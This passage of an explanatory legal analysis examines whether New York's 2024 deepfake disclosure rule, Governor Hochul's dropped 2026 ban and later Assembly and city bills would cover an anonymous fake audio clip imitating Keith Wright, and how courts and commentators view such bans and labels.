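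Dickens was more likely to count as a candidate. Under section 14-100, a person can become a candidate without a formal declaration by accepting contributions towards a future nomination, so an incumbent raising money for re-election could qualify. But the clip imitated Keith Wright talking about her and did not contain her own voice or likeness, and the right to sue does not extend to someone a fake only insults. Jordan Wright, her would-be successor, was not in the recording either. Neither Dickens nor Keith Wright, who was probably not a candidate, would therefore have had a clear right to sue.

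### Hochul's proposed ban

Hochul's 2026 proposal would have prohibited some fakes even if they carried a label. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Pushes Tags on AI Content, No Political Deepfakes in NY* (2026) reported that it was in the budget she released on 20 January. According to the state's memorandum, the ban would have applied in the 90 days before an election to anyone who distributed materially deceptive media without the written consent of the person depicted. It would have covered only distributors who intended to influence the result and knew, or had reason to know, that the material was deceptive. Political communications containing such media would also have had to carry data identifying the user who created or modified it. The proposed starting date was 1 January 2027, after Hochul's own re-election contest. Queens Daily Eagle's *Hochul wants to ban AI in political campaigns*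 reported that Gonzalez, who had sponsored the 2024 revision, supported the plan.

Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, called the proposal "blatantly unconstitutional" in Gothamist's February column. She argued that the First Amendment protects offensive speech whether AI or a human voice produces it. Hochul's spokesperson Kristin Devoe replied that the plan "targets one thing", malicious deepfakes that impersonate real people to influence elections. She said it was "ridiculous" to suggest the plan would jail comedians.

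Hochul's plan applied to materially deceptive media, whether or not it was offensive, so it would not cover a crude cartoon that nobody could mistake for reality. But Devoe addressed only how much the ban would cover, not why the state should forbid a convincing fake when it could require a label. In the same column, civil liberties groups made the related point that false impersonation, forgery and fraud are already crimes. Benji Federman, a Republican county chair, objected that AI lets candidates with little money produce campaign material they could not otherwise afford.

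The ban would probably not have covered the Wright clip, because it applied only in the 90 days before an election. The election the clip was most likely to affect, the Assembly primary in June, was about five months away. Otherwise, the ban suited the case better than the 2024 rule does. It required the consent of any "depicted individual", so the fake did not have to imitate a candidate, and its lower standard of knowledge might have covered people who kept forwarding the audio after Wright's denial. Someone would still have had to show that the unknown maker meant to influence an election and not merely to embarrass Wright or start a quarrel.

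Two later bills would have changed some of these answers. In March 2026, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel introduced a separate ban, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the election law* (2026). The period it covers begins when candidates may start collecting petition signatures, normally in late February for a June primary, so a January clip would again have been too early. The bill also requires actual knowledge. LegiPlex's *Bill A10715* (2026) records a favourable committee report on 31 March and no later progress.

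Assemblymember Sarahana Shrestha's bill of 29 July, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the election law, in relation to political communication* (2026), would replace the labelling duty with a year-round ban. This would have removed the timing problem in Wright's case. Violators could owe up to $10,000 for each offence plus three times what they spent on making and promoting the fake. But the bill still covers only political communications, and it ties the penalty to the clause that allows candidates to sue. It would not have made it easier for a party leader who was not a candidate to start a case.

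### How courts have treated bans

Rulings on other states' laws give some support to Strossen's prediction. Courts have struck down election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii on First Amendment grounds, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, cited in Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026). These rulings would not bind a court judging a New York law, and the laws are worded differently. Minnesota and Texas still prohibit political deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland prohibits them all year.

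Scholars who spoke to Newsday in July 2026 distinguished between bans and labels. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, thought a complete ban on generative AI in political communication was unlikely to survive in court, and preferred clear disclosure with penalties. His prediction does not apply directly to Hochul's proposal, which was narrower than a complete ban. Francesca Procaccini of Vanderbilt Law School thought courts might accept labels because they had accepted campaign finance disclosure rules. Thomas Healy of Seton Hall was less confident, and expected challenges to disclosure laws that might succeed. Labels are thus legally safer than bans, although Velez also doubted that they have much effect on voters.

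### New York law in late 2026

Hochul proposed a deepfake ban in her budget bill, but the ban was no longer in the bill when she signed it on 27 May 2026. The summary in LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026) omits both Part S, which contained the ban, and Part R, which would have punished people who knowingly spread false information about elections. Newsday reported in July that New York had a disclosure requirement but no ban, and that no court had tested the requirement. In early September, 404 Media still described the disclosure rule as the law.

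The public dispute over that rule has concerned very different material. In May, Bruce Blakeman, the Republican nominee for governor, posted an AI video of Hochul and New York City mayor Zohran Mamdani in the style of the cartoon South Park. His campaign denied breaking the law but added a disclaimer after City & State asked about it. By 17 July, Newsday had counted at least 17 Blakeman videos that appeared to contain AI-generated material, some without a label. The campaign called the videos satire.

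Jay Jacobs, who chairs the state Democratic Party, complained to the State Board of Elections on 10 August. The board declined to comment, Newsday reported, and there is no published decision on the complaint. Its enforcement division had earlier not responded when the newspaper asked whether it had ever investigated a breach of the rule. Blakeman's South Park cartoons are clearly campaign messages from a known source and are hard to mistake for reality. The Wright clip was convincing, but it had no identifiable source or known link to a campaign. A ruling on the cartoons might clarify the satire exemption without settling whether the law covers an anonymous recording in a group text.

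New York City has its own pending bill, which Julie Menin introduced in the City Council on 29 January 2026. *NYC Council Introduction 12* (intro.nyc, 2026) lists it as laid over, meaning that the committee postponed action. The bill would require candidates for city office, and groups that spend independently on city races, to tell the city's Campaign Finance Board when they use AI-generated material in political advertising. It would also bar them from removing the data that shows which tool produced the material. The bill would not cover an anonymous clip about a state Assembly seat unless its maker was one of those candidates or groups and had used it in a city race.
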